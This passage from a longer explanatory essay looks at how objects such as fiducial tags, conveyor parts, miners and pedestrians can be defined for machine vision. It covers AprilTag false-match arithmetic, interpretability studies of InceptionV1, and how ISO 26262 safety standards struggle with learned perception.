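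The fourth step relies on geometry. Suppose a tag is turned 60° away from the camera, and its left edge appears 240 pixels tall, its right edge 160 pixels tall, and the two edges 100 pixels apart. The tag's centre lies where the diagonals cross, which is 60 pixels from the left edge rather than 50. The border and grid together are eight cells wide, so a cell is 12.5 pixels wide on average. A program that spaced the cells evenly would therefore misplace the centre by 10 pixels, which is most of a cell.

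The general formula for a point (x, y) on the tag gives its position (u, v) in the image as

u = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1) and v = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1).

There are eight unknown numbers, a to h. Each corner gives two equations, one for u and one for v, so four corners are exactly enough to find them.

To read the cells, the program uses the black border and white margin to measure how bright black and white are in the current light. Suppose the margin has a brightness of 200 on the left and 90 on the right, where a shadow falls, and the border has a brightness of 60 on the left and 20 on the right. The threshold halfway between black and white is 130 on the left and 55 on the right. A white cell in the shadow with a brightness of 85 is therefore read as white, whereas a single threshold of 130 would have made it black.

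These steps handle the changes that made a dark coat hard to define in pixels. From a new viewpoint, the sides of a flat square remain straight and its corners still fix the position of every cell. Dimmer light darkens the border along with the cells. Tags also don't vary the way coats do, because whoever prints a tag takes its pattern from a list.

### How often would a random pattern pass?

The search for quadrilaterals is designed to accept too many shapes so that it rarely misses a tag. In Olson's example image, which contains two tags, the program finds four quadrilaterals. One of the extra two combines three sides of a tag with the edge of the paper, and the other surrounds a single cell. The program discards both because neither contains a valid code.

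The list of codes therefore has to rule out nearly everything that isn't a tag. There are 2^36 (about 69 billion) ways to fill the grid. *Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, by Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson, confirms that the 36h11 family uses only 587 of them. Any two codes differ in at least 11 cells, however they are rotated. A tag with two misread cells still differs from every other code in at least nine cells, so the program can safely correct the mistakes.

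But tolerating mistakes also makes it easier for a random pattern to pass. If the program allows up to two wrong cells, the number of patterns it accepts for one code in one orientation is

1 + 36 + (36 × 35)/2 = 667.

The first term is the code itself, the second counts the patterns with one wrong cell, and the third counts those with two. The program doesn't know which way up the tag is, so it tries all four rotations. The chance that a random pattern passes is therefore

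(587 × 4 × 667) / 2^36 = 1,566,116 / 68,719,476,736,

or about 1 in 44,000. If the program allowed no wrong cells, the chance would be about 1 in 29 million.

In *AprilTag 2*, Wang and Olson tested a redesigned detector on 421,049 photographs of natural scenes that contained no tags. The detector found 13,623,725 quadrilaterals and accepted only six as tags, even though it allowed up to two wrong cells. The calculation for random patterns gives a rate of 1 in 44,000, which predicts about 310 false tags. Wang and Olson give a theoretical rate of 0.000570%, which predicts 78. Their rate is a quarter of the first one and matches what the formula gives without the four rotations.

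Six false tags in 421,049 images is an extremely low rate for a vision program. A pedestrian detector set to 0.1 false positives per image would produce about 42,000 in the same number of images.

The real rate is lower than predicted partly because the designers chose patterns that rarely occur by accident. An all-black code, for example, would match any dark square. Olson's program for generating codes rejects any pattern that can be drawn with fewer than a minimum number of rectangles, typically ten. He tested ten versions of a smaller family of tags, each with a different minimum, on 180,829 photographs. With a minimum of nine or ten rectangles, false matches were rarer than they would be for random patterns.

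Krogius and colleagues later compared three ways of measuring a pattern's complexity, using a newer layout with 41 data cells. With three wrong cells allowed, tags chosen by counting rectangles produced 99 false matches, and those chosen by counting connected areas produced 105. Tags chosen by the total length of the boundaries between black and white cells produced 44, so Krogius and colleagues adopted that measure.

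So even these designers used photographs to choose a formula, much as Dalal and Triggs did for HOG. But nobody had to label the photographs, because the designers knew that none of them contained a tag and that any detection was therefore false.

The new layout also has 2,115 codes instead of 587, and any two of them differ in at least 12 cells. With two wrong cells allowed, the chance of a random match falls to about 1 in 300,000. The project's page on ROS Index, *AprilTag 3*, now recommends this layout and lists an update from August 2026, so hand-written marker detectors are still in use.

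### Damaged tags and poor images

AprilTag's definition fits a clean, flat, fully visible tag, and the detector becomes less reliable as a real tag departs from that description. WPILib tells teams to mount tags on something rigid because the detector treats them as flat. Noise can produce false tags, and shadows or glare across the border can shift the detected edges. The robot may then misjudge its position even if it reads the right code.

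The original detector could bridge large gaps in a border, so it could often find a partly hidden tag. Wang and Olson dropped this ability in the second version because users had told them it was seldom useful. A partly hidden tag often has misread cells too, and most users had turned off error correction to avoid false matches. In exchange, the new detector was faster and produced about a quarter as many candidate quadrilaterals. Ignoring partly hidden people would be a serious defect in a pedestrian detector, but the owner of a tag can move it to a clearer spot.

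A tag's cells also become too small to read from far enough away. Again, one can change the tag. Krogius and colleagues marked a drone's landing pad with small tags nested inside larger ones. The drone's camera, with a resolution of only 640 by 480 pixels, could detect at least one of the tags from 8 centimetres to about 16 metres away.

A copy of a tag is less of a problem than a poster of a person. An AprilTag is defined only by its printed pattern, so a sharp photograph of one is also an AprilTag, and the program is right to report it. But if somebody hangs the copy on another wall, it will mislead a robot that relies on the tag's listed position.

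Researchers have also trained neural networks to find markers in dark or blurred images, where the networks can outperform hand-written detectors. As with the aircraft system ACAS Xu, they used learning even though a definition exists. The definition still helps with training, because a program can use it to draw any marker into an image and record the correct label.

### A line of light on a conveyor

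In 1979, engineers at General Motors described CONSIGHT, a system that let a robot pick up parts lying anywhere on a moving conveyor belt and pointing in any direction. A dirty metal part may be about as bright as the dirty belt beneath it, so a program that looks for edges in an ordinary picture could easily miss part of the outline. CONSIGHT avoided this problem by changing the lighting.

A lamp shone at a slant, casting a narrow line of light across the belt, and a camera pointed straight down at where the line fell. On an empty belt, the camera recorded an unbroken bright line. When a part passed through, the light hit the top of the part before reaching the belt, so that section of the line shifted sideways, out of the camera's narrow view.

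How far the line shifts depends on the part's height. If the light comes in at 45°, a part 20 millimetres tall shifts the line by 20 millimetres. The definition of a part is then "wherever the line is dark", and a program can apply it with a single brightness threshold.

With only one lamp, a tall part would block the light and darken the line before the part got there. The engineers therefore aimed a second lamp at the same line from the other side. The line stays bright if either beam reaches it, so it goes dark only where a part covers the belt.

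The camera recorded one row of points at a time, and the rows built up a two-dimensional image as the belt moved. Suppose the points are 1 millimetre apart and the camera records a row each time the belt advances 1 millimetre. If points 90 to 139 are dark in 80 successive rows, the part is a rectangle 50 millimetres wide and 80 millimetres long. From a silhouette like this, the program can calculate the part's position and orientation, and the robot can follow the moving belt and grasp the part.

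The definition covers anything tall enough to shift the line, so a dropped glove would count as a part. Two touching parts would form one silhouette, and a sheet of paper would be too thin to detect. If both lamps failed, the whole width of the belt would seem occupied. A factory can prevent most of these errors by controlling what goes on the belt and keeping the parts apart.

The line of light is not enough to tell different parts apart. For that, one can compare measurements of the silhouette, such as its area, with those of known parts. Holland, Rossol and colleagues (1980) report in *A Vision–Controlled Robot for Part Transfer* that users could easily retrain the system for a wide range of complex curved parts. The system therefore used a hand-written rule to find parts and some learning from examples to identify them.

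*Vision system sorts castings at General Motors Canada* (Baumann and Wilmshurst, 1982) describes CONSIGHT's first use in production, at a foundry in Ontario. With three robots, the system sorted up to six kinds of casting at up to 1,400 an hour. Less than a decade earlier, MIT's main vision system had been limited to flat-faced objects. CONSIGHT could handle curved castings because it didn't have to interpret their shading, surface markings or background.

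### Detecting a tag instead of a miner

Controlling the environment can even remove the need to recognise people. Continuous mining machines, which cut coal in underground mines, can crush anyone standing too close. A proximity detection system stops the machine before it hits a miner. Each miner wears an electronic device, and the systems approved for these machines in the United States measure its distance from the machine instead of trying to recognise a human body.

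*Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015), a rule from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), made these systems compulsory. It was published on January 15 and took effect on March 16. Machines built after March 16 had to comply by November 16, 2015, and the last of the older machines had until March 16, 2018. An MSHA notice from 2024 still lists the requirement. The rule exempts full-face machines, which cut the whole width of a tunnel at once, because the agency found no history of such accidents with them.

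According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), proximity detection could have prevented 34 deaths and about 238 injuries involving continuous mining machines between 1984 and 2013. Training miners to keep clear had not been enough. By January 2015, mines had fitted 425 of their 863 continuous mining machines with proximity detection systems.

The rule states what a system must do without defining what a person looks like:

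- It must stop a machine that is travelling or repositioning before the machine touches a miner, unless the miner is in the driver's compartment.
- Before stopping the machine, it must give a sound and a light signal on the worn device and a light signal on the machine.
- It must prevent the machine from moving if any part of the system mounted on it isn't working properly.

When people wear devices, a sensor can meet a requirement like Salay and Czarnecki's "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" by measuring distance. This works in a mine because its operators can control who enters the working area and what they wear. The rule requires a device for every miner in that area, about seven people on average.

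The agency first proposed that machines stop at least 3 feet, or about 0.9 metres, from a miner. Mining companies and others objected that the distance readings were too imprecise and that conditions varied too much. The final rule therefore lets each mine choose the stopping zone, as long as the machine stops before contact. If a machine travels 0.5 metres while stopping and the distance reading can be off by 0.4 metres, the system has to trigger the stop while the measured distance is still at least 0.9 metres. A slippery floor would require a larger zone.

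The agency notes that the approved systems cannot detect a miner who isn't wearing a device, which is their main weakness. A camera-based detector might detect an unexpected visitor without one. The opposite error is also possible, since a device left on the floor beside the machine would stop it even with no one there.

The rule also doesn't apply while the machine is cutting coal. The operator often has to stand close to it then, and moving away could put them in the path of other vehicles. The machine moves more slowly while cutting, and none of the 34 deaths happened then. So even with a reliable measure of who is nearby, somebody still had to decide when being nearby is dangerous.

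### Traffic signs

Traffic signs are an intermediate case. A road authority specifies each sign's shape, colours and symbols before anyone makes it, much as AprilTag's designers specify their codes. But it designs the signs for human drivers and can't control the light, the weather or the angle from which a camera records them. Even a complete specification of the printed sign therefore doesn't fully define how the sign will look in an image.

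Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, compared how well people and programs recognize German traffic signs. They collected 51,840 images of more than 1,700 signs while driving in daylight, and sorted them into 43 classes. People and programs then named the sign in each of 12,630 test images. The table gives the scores from the 2011 competition and the approximate number of mistakes each implies.

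| Method | Correct | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Group of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average person | 98.84% | 147 |
| Single convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| HOG features with decision trees | 96.14% | 488 |
| HOG features with a linear classifier | 95.68% | 546 |

These scores are now out of date. The benchmark's website, run by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, later listed a network with 99.71%, which would mean about 37 mistakes. It also lists an entry at 98.97% that uses filters based on patches of colour, so methods other than neural networks could come close.

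As on the Caltech benchmark, the HOG entries used trained classifiers, so they don't test a fully hand-written rule. The task was also easier than the one a car faces, because the images were already cropped around the signs. Houben et al. (2013) later created a separate test for finding signs in whole street scenes.

Hand-designed features benefited from the fixed colours that people had chosen for traffic signs. Stallkamp and colleagues tried two versions of HOG, only one of which distinguished dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones. Making this distinction raised the linear classifier's score from 93.18% to 95.68%. The same distinction had made HOG worse at finding pedestrians, whose clothes vary in colour, but it is a reliable clue for signs.

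However, traffic signs lack some of the features that make AprilTags easy to read. Any two AprilTag codes differ in at least 11 of 36 cells, but some speed-limit signs differ in only one digit. The smallest images in the benchmark are 15 pixels across, which leaves only a few pixels for each digit. Speed-limit signs accounted for more than 70% of the best person's mistakes.

The best group of networks made different mistakes. More than 15% of those mistakes came from a single diamond-shaped priority sign, in images so overexposed that most of its yellow centre had disappeared. People can usually recognise this sign from its shape alone. The networks also failed on a few signs with reflections or graffiti, which people identified easily.

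## Can a definition be extracted from a network or written by an AI?

Carmakers use trained networks to detect pedestrians because pedestrians, unlike road signs, can't be standardised. The success of these networks suggests two further ways to get a definition. People could study a trained network and write down the rule it applies, or ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to write a rule.

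A definition extracted from a network or written by an AI would have to be one that people can understand, unlike a network's millions of weights. They would also have to be able to check it without simply running it on images.

### Reading a network like a program

Chris Olah, who led much of the early research on this at OpenAI, wanted to know how networks do "things that we don't know how to do", as he said in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares a network to a program with missing code, in lines such as "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???". A neuron here is a learned feature that adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer and replaces a negative total with zero. Researchers can fill in the blanks by first working out what each neuron responds to, then reading the weights that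 connect the neurons.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to extract definitions from InceptionV1, the Google network that won the ImageNet contest in 2014. One of its neurons responds to cars. It combines earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responds when the windows are at the top of the image area it covers and the wheels are at the bottom.

Suppose the weight for windows is 1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, and the weights for wheels are reversed. An upright car whose windows give 0.8 and whose wheels give 0.9 scores 1.7. If the car is upside down, the score is −1.7 and the neuron's output is zero. Someone who reads these weights can predict that the neuron will miss an overturned car without testing it on one. Other neurons might still detect the car.

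The rule "windows above wheels" could have come from a hand-written structural description. But in the network, "wheel" stands for a calculation that starts from the pixels, and the formula with "Leg" and "Torso" had no such calculation for its terms.

However, people choose the names. Researchers call a neuron a wheel detector after looking at generated images and photographs that make it respond strongly. The name summarises those images and may be wrong for others. The readable rule therefore describes the network's formula but can't replace it.

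The network's rules can also be more elaborate than a person would expect. InceptionV1 has separate sets of neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each set suppresses the other, and a later neuron responds to either. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, since a neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

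In *Curve Detectors* (2020), the most thorough study of this kind, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curved edges in a different orientation. They expected to need a week to understand the neurons but spent months.

To test one neuron, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded. He labelled each as a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve in an opposing orientation or something unrelated. Strong responses nearly always came from curves. Weak responses were much more common and came from a wider mix of images. When the researchers weighted the responses by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the neuron's apparent errors were faint curves that Cammarata had missed, so his labels were not a perfect standard.

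The network builds its curve detectors in stages. The first layers detect edges in small patches, the next combine these into lines and small curves, and a later layer combines those into larger curves. At each point along the larger curve, the weights are positive for pieces that run in the right direction and negative for pieces that bend the opposite way.

A simplified detector for an arc like the top of a wheel checks the direction of a line at three points. The line should rise on the left, run level in the middle and fall on the right. The detector adds 1 for each piece with the right direction and subtracts 1 for each piece with the wrong one, so a matching arc scores 3. A level straight line is right only in the middle, so it scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the neuron turns into zero.

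### Setting the weights by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building curve detectors from scratch. Olah set the weights himself, without looking at the originals. Rohin Shah puts the number of parameters at around 50,000 in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the work.

Nobody had to work out all 50,000 numbers separately, because the ten detectors are rotated copies of one design, and so are many of the neurons that feed them. Shah estimates that this symmetry makes the amount to understand about 50 times smaller, which would leave the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

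The handmade detectors responded to artificial curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations. But they worked in greyscale and handled colours and textures less well.

The researchers also put the handmade detectors into the network in place of the learned ones. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, reports that switching off the original curve neurons reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and that the handmade ones recovered half of that loss. Neel Nanda, another researcher in the field, describes the same result more favourably in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, where he says the handmade neurons "(mostly)" restored the original performance. "Half" is the safer reading because only Christiano gives figures.

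Even recovering half the loss may overstate what the researchers had understood. Christiano points out that the experiment was so small that the result could be noise, though he doubts that all of it was. He also suspects that switching neurons off may harm a network far more than training it without them would. If so, a crude substitute that got only the general level of activity right might recover half the loss. He would be much more convinced by a handmade version that worked at least as well as the original, which he thought was achievable with more effort. Nanda's list still includes adding colour to the curve detectors and writing other parts of the network by hand.

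The experiment shows that a person can write a learned feature as explicit arithmetic on pixels and get a working version. But the rest of the network, including everything that uses curves to recognize cars and dogs, kept its trained weights.

### From a curve to a pedestrian

Curves were a convenient choice because geometry already defines them. A program can draw an arc with any radius, orientation and colour, so the right answer is known in advance. The researchers used such drawings to map how each neuron responded. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in an arc could alter the response dramatically. Testing a pedestrian detector in the same way would require a simulator that already contained much of the definition of "pedestrian".

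Curve detectors are also only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can follow every connection back to the image. A neuron in the next layer was harder to interpret. It seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* treats the choice between "curve" and "tilted circle" as a matter of judgement.

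A pedestrian detector would contain many such neurons, and somebody would have to make these judgements for each. Christiano thinks that curve detectors may be among the easiest parts of a network to replace, and that even one randomly chosen neuron could be much harder.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

Some neurons have no single meaning to write down. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared a subtle property and concluded that they didn't. Images generated to activate the neuron showed either cat features or shiny car fronts. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

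A similar problem arises in the layer after the car detector. InceptionV1 has no neuron just for cars there, and instead spreads the information about them over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons.

For example, suppose three neurons each respond to a different breed of dog, and all three also respond to cars. If only one neuron is active, the image shows a dog of that breed, and if all three are active, it shows a car. The three neurons can represent four concepts this way as long as the three breeds rarely appear together. But the line of code for "car" would be "terrier and spaniel and poodle", which describes the calculation accurately but is useless as a definition of a car.

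One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is more likely than a neuron to have a single meaning. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the same network, separated the meanings of some neurons that had several, and found additional curve detectors. The earlier study had noticed gaps in the orientations that its ten neurons covered.

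Finding meaningful features doesn't guarantee that they explain the network's answer. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified a circuit, or group of connected features, that seemed responsible for a concept in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. When the researchers switched off everything else, the output fell almost to the level it had with all the features off. Leaving on a random group of the same size instead worked about as well.

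When the researchers restored the most active 3–4% of the other features, the output returned nearly to normal. When they used the random group instead of the real circuit, the output didn't recover, no matter how many other features they restored. The circuit was therefore necessary, but it relied on features left out of it, so a definition based on the circuit alone would have failed on the images it was meant to explain.

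*Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* offers a more hopeful example, a network with 60 million parameters that predicts how cells in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, respond to images. The researchers compressed it into similarly accurate models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer. A formula can thus be far smaller than the network needed to find it. But predicting the response of brain cells is a different task from recognising an object, and 12,000 numbers are still too many to check by reading.

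Progress on image networks has also been slow because few people work on them. Nanda notes that most researchers in this field have moved to language models, which they expect to matter more.

### Programs that call learned detectors

Language models offer another route because they can write programs. ViperGPT, which Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick of Columbia University presented in 2023, answers questions about images by giving a language model the question and a list of available functions. The model then writes a short Python program that calls those functions. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, it writes a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children.

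A definition of "pedestrian" in this style might be:

```
def pedestrians(image):
    result = []
    for person in find(image, "person"):
        if ask(person, "In or on a vehicle?") == "no":
            result.append(person)
    return result
```

This program is close to the earlier definition, "a living human being who is not in or on a vehicle", and anyone who knows a little Python can check its logic. It excludes cyclists and includes someone pushing a bicycle. It doesn't check whether the person is alive, so it may accept a poster of a person. A carmaker could debate these choices before running the program on any images.

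However, "find" and "ask" are trained networks. In ViperGPT, "find" calls a detector that takes the name of an object, much as SAM 3 does, and other functions call networks that answer questions or estimate distances. The program specifies how the concepts combine, but it relies on the networks to recognize a "person" or a "vehicle". Parikh and Zitnick's experiments with human workers suggest that combining the parts is easier than recognizing them.

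The readable half is still useful. If the program misses a man beside a parked van, an engineer can see whether "find" failed to detect him or "ask" wrongly returned that he was in the van. If the carmaker decides that people on scooters should count, the engineer can change one line instead of relabelling thousands of images.

### Programs that use only pixels

One could also ask a language model to write a detector that uses only arithmetic on pixels and calls no trained network. The model's training data would contain much more about past attempts than most programmers know, since methods such as HOG are widely described. One could run the program on labelled images, give the model the program's errors, ask for a better version and repeat this thousands of times.

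This would be a kind of training, because the labels determine which version is kept. But the result might be a short program instead of millions of weights, which would be new evidence about whether a readable rule for pedestrians exists.

It would count as such evidence only if the program did not simply contain a trained classifier's numbers. A language model could copy the 3,781 numbers of a HOG detector into a Python file, but that would make them no easier to understand. The final test would also need images that played no part in the search, because the best of 1,000 programs that guess at random between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" will get about 55% of 1,000 windows right by luck.

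Suppose such a search produced a readable 200-line program that missed only 5% of pedestrians at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Someone reading it might discover that it requires two visible legs and will therefore miss a woman standing behind a parked car. Salay and Czarnecki wanted a specification to give this kind of insight.

Reading the program would not show that it is correct, though. Mathematicians proved that fast tests for prime numbers are correct, but nobody could do the same for this program, because there would be no separate definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels to compare it with. People would still have to run it on images and check the results.

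## What does a safety standard lose without a definition?

A carmaker can't check a pedestrian detector against a separate definition of "pedestrian", whether the detector is a trained network or a program written by an AI. This is a problem under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, because the standard relies on comparing each piece of work with a written statement of what it should do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in November 2011 to address dangers caused by malfunctions.

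### From safety goal to code

Under ISO 26262, engineers first list hazards, such as a car that brakes hard for no reason. For each hazard they write a safety goal and rate the risk from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. They then turn the goal into more and more detailed requirements until a programmer can implement them.

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012) examines how well this process suits systems that react to their surroundings. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues wrote it while working for the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch. The first two rows of the table use the paper's example of an emergency brake, and the other two continue it with invented details.

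| Level | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The emergency brake must not activate unintentionally | Validation of the whole system |
| Requirement | The brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle | Acceptance test |
| Architecture | One module measures distance and another decides whether to brake | Integration test |
| Module | The second module sends "brake" only if the distance is below 10 metres and shrinking | Module test |

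Engineers call this the V-model because they draw the requirements down the left side of a V and the tests up the right. They also check each level against the one above, by review, simulation or sometimes proof. If every test and check passes, they can argue that the code meets the safety goal. They set out this argument in a safety case, which lets a reader trace each hazard to the software that is supposed to prevent it.

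Every step down the V also relies on an assumption about the world. In the second row of the table, the assumption is that braking is unintended when there is no obstacle. Spanfelner and colleagues call such an assumption a deductive model. The checks in ISO 26262 can show that engineers applied the assumption correctly, but not that it is true.

### An airbag and a pothole

An airbag should open in an accident and stay closed otherwise. Its control unit can't detect an accident directly, so engineers specify a certain acceleration in a certain direction instead. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a court case in which a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash. The airbag opened and caused an accident, although the software had met its specification.

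They call this model of an accident oversimplified because it gives the same result for two events that should have different results. The man and the life-size poster posed a similar problem for a camera. But the airbag model is complete, since it specifies what to do for every possible acceleration, and engineers can study its weaknesses before they build anything.

Suppose potholes produce readings of up to 12 units and crashes produce at least 10, so readings between 10 and 12 are ambiguous. With a threshold of 11, the airbag would open for the worst potholes and stay closed in the mildest crashes. Engineers could measure how often each error happens and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the ambiguous range is usually small enough not to matter.

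Object recognition is different because its model is underspecified. People know every image should have a right answer, but they can supply answers only for a sample of images. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving cover a tiny part of what a car may encounter. Training on the sample determines the answers for everything else.

Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to samples from a sine wave. For example, the sines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are about 0.100, 0.199 and 0.296, so the line y = x fits all three to within 0.005. At x = 3, however, the line gives 3, but the sine is only 0.14. No one could detect this problem from the three samples alone, and no straight line would follow the whole wave.

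### Correct code and an unmet goal

With an underspecified model, the requirements in the middle of the V describe a general learning program rather than the task. The program becomes a pedestrian detector only after training. Engineers can test that each artificial neuron adds up its inputs correctly and that the training procedure changes the weights as intended, but these tests would also pass if the network had learned to find cats instead of pedestrians.

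The software could therefore be free of programming errors and the car could still fail to brake for a man pushing a pram. If the man's image was not among the samples, no software requirement specifies the correct answer. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that only tests of the whole system against its safety goals, at the top of the V, can show whether the learned model is good enough. Engineers must also define "good enough" by setting an acceptable rate of remaining errors.

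The airbag case shows that a complete specification doesn't guarantee safety, but it does let someone examine the specification and ask what else could produce the same acceleration. Spanfelner and colleagues claim that nobody can judge the effects of an underspecified model in advance, even in theory. This is slightly too strong, since the designer of a HOG detector knows before training that two windows with identical features will get the same answer. But the designer can't work out from this which pedestrians the detector will miss.

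### Counting the methods that remain

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much of ISO 26262 engineers can still use. The 2011 edition recommends 83 methods for developing software. Fifteen are for verifying the architecture and the code, such as having people read the code, and 23 are for testing units and their integration. Most of the others concern design, coding style and error handling.

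Salay and Czarnecki considered two obstacles separately: a missing specification and a model that people can't interpret. The table gives the weighted share of methods that they judged still applicable.

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an uninterpretable model | 26% | 97% |

Someone who can't follow a network's calculations can't inspect them for mistakes, but can still run the network and compare its outputs with a specification. Without a specification, test cases are hard to derive from requirements. Even without one, people can inspect an interpretable pedestrian classifier for bad logic, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

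For each risk level a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a).

The sums run over all the verification methods or all the testing methods. C(m) is 1 if method m is still applicable and 0 if it isn't. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends method m at risk level a, 1 if it recommends it and 0 if it makes no recommendation. The percentages in the table are averages over the four risk levels.

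The standard's four error-handling methods illustrate how the weights work, though they are in neither column of the table. At level C, graceful degradation is highly recommended (weight 2) and the other three are recommended (weight 1 each), so the weights add up to 5. If engineers couldn't use graceful degradation, the score would be 3/5, or 60%, even though they could still use the other three methods.

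The scores measure how many recommended methods engineers can apply, not how many faults those methods would find. For example, testing every neuron may count as applicable, but Spanfelner and colleagues consider it of little use for showing that a car meets its safety goals. The scores also depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of each method. The standard deviations they report, at most 0.03, describe variation between risk levels, not how far another pair of experts might disagree.

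A typical pedestrian detector has no complete specification and is also hard to interpret, so neither row describes it. A method that works despite both obstacles should also work when there is only one. Therefore, at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain for such a detector.

### Can data be the specification?

Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that a carmaker could use labelled images in place of the missing specification, because a training set, unlike a specification, gives the right answer only for the cases it contains. The set may also be unrepresentative, and a model may learn its accidental details.

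Dangerous situations are often rare. If one training image in 50,000 shows a person lying in the road, a set of 100,000 images has two examples. The model could get both wrong with almost no effect on its average score.

The world can also change after training. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pandemic in which pedestrians start wearing masks. A requirement to detect all pedestrians would still apply, but images collected earlier would no longer show what many pedestrians look like.

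Delseny and colleagues take the opposite view in their white paper on certification, arguing that data can complete written requirements and may sometimes be the only way to specify what a system should do. Data also influence the system's behaviour in ways that nobody wrote down. They therefore want engineers to treat the dataset as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards, including correctness, completeness and consistency. The images should also represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

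Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative without knowing the distribution it came from, and nobody knows the distribution of all street scenes. They contrast this with a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms. The mammograms all show the same part of the body and were recorded by a carefully calibrated process. The main sources of variation, such as age, are known, so engineers can check whether each group has enough images. For images from an open environment, engineers can detect some gaps but can't guarantee that there are none.

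Requiring the data to be correct also requires a standard other than the labels for judging them. If the labels were the whole specification, a label that marked a tree as a pedestrian would be correct by definition. The researchers who corrected the Caltech labels could find mistakes only because they could recognise pedestrians without the labels. Marko and colleagues call training data an "implicit specification", and note that neither the data nor the requirement behind them is mathematically precise.

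The two sides agree on much of the practical work. Salay and Czarnecki also want written requirements for the dataset and the strongest partial specification that developers can find. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call the data a specification. The term is reasonable in the sense that people use labelled images to show a training program what they want. But the V-model needs a specification that lets someone work out the right answer for a new image, and labelled images don't do that.

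### How engineers work without the chain

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies about this problem, including software developers, safety engineers and data-labelling specialists. One said that the team would not work down the V-model from requirements, because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". The team planned to start with rough requirements and use road tests to find out how the car should behave.

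Others still tried to break down a safety goal. One used the example of a limit of one collision per billion hours, which engineers would divide among the parts of the system. Testing the whole car can't easily replace this work. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit, a company would need about three billion hours of driving without a collision, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars about 340 years of driving day and night.

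Engineers can also use several sensors and algorithms, so that one may detect a pedestrian another misses. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. But Delseny and colleagues warn that independence is hard to demonstrate for learned systems. Two cameras may both miss a child mostly hidden by a parked van.

Participants had the most trouble extending the chain to the data. One could estimate how accurate a function had to be but not how precisely annotators should therefore draw their boxes. Another asked how to tell whether a dataset included a wide enough variety of children. A third wondered whether a detector that found every pedestrian would be acceptable if only half its boxes were correct. The safety goal for the emergency brake suggests it would not be, at least if the car braked for every box.

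Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through an open call to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, and interviewed most of them in groups. The study therefore can't show how common these problems are, but it does show that people who build such systems encounter the gap Spanfelner and colleagues had described a decade earlier. One participant said that the parts of a car that don't rely on learning can still follow the traditional process.

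### The current standards

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover systems that are unsafe even when nothing malfunctions. ISO instead dealt with this in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise because a specification is insufficient or a system doesn't perform well enough, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

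Engineers must reduce these risks through design, verification and validation, and continue to do so after the car is on the road. The 2022 edition covers all levels of driving automation and adds a chapter on the operation phase. The edition is not intended for airbags and other existing systems that engineers have well-trusted methods for checking. Spanfelner and colleagues had used the airbag to argue that such weaknesses also affect mature systems.

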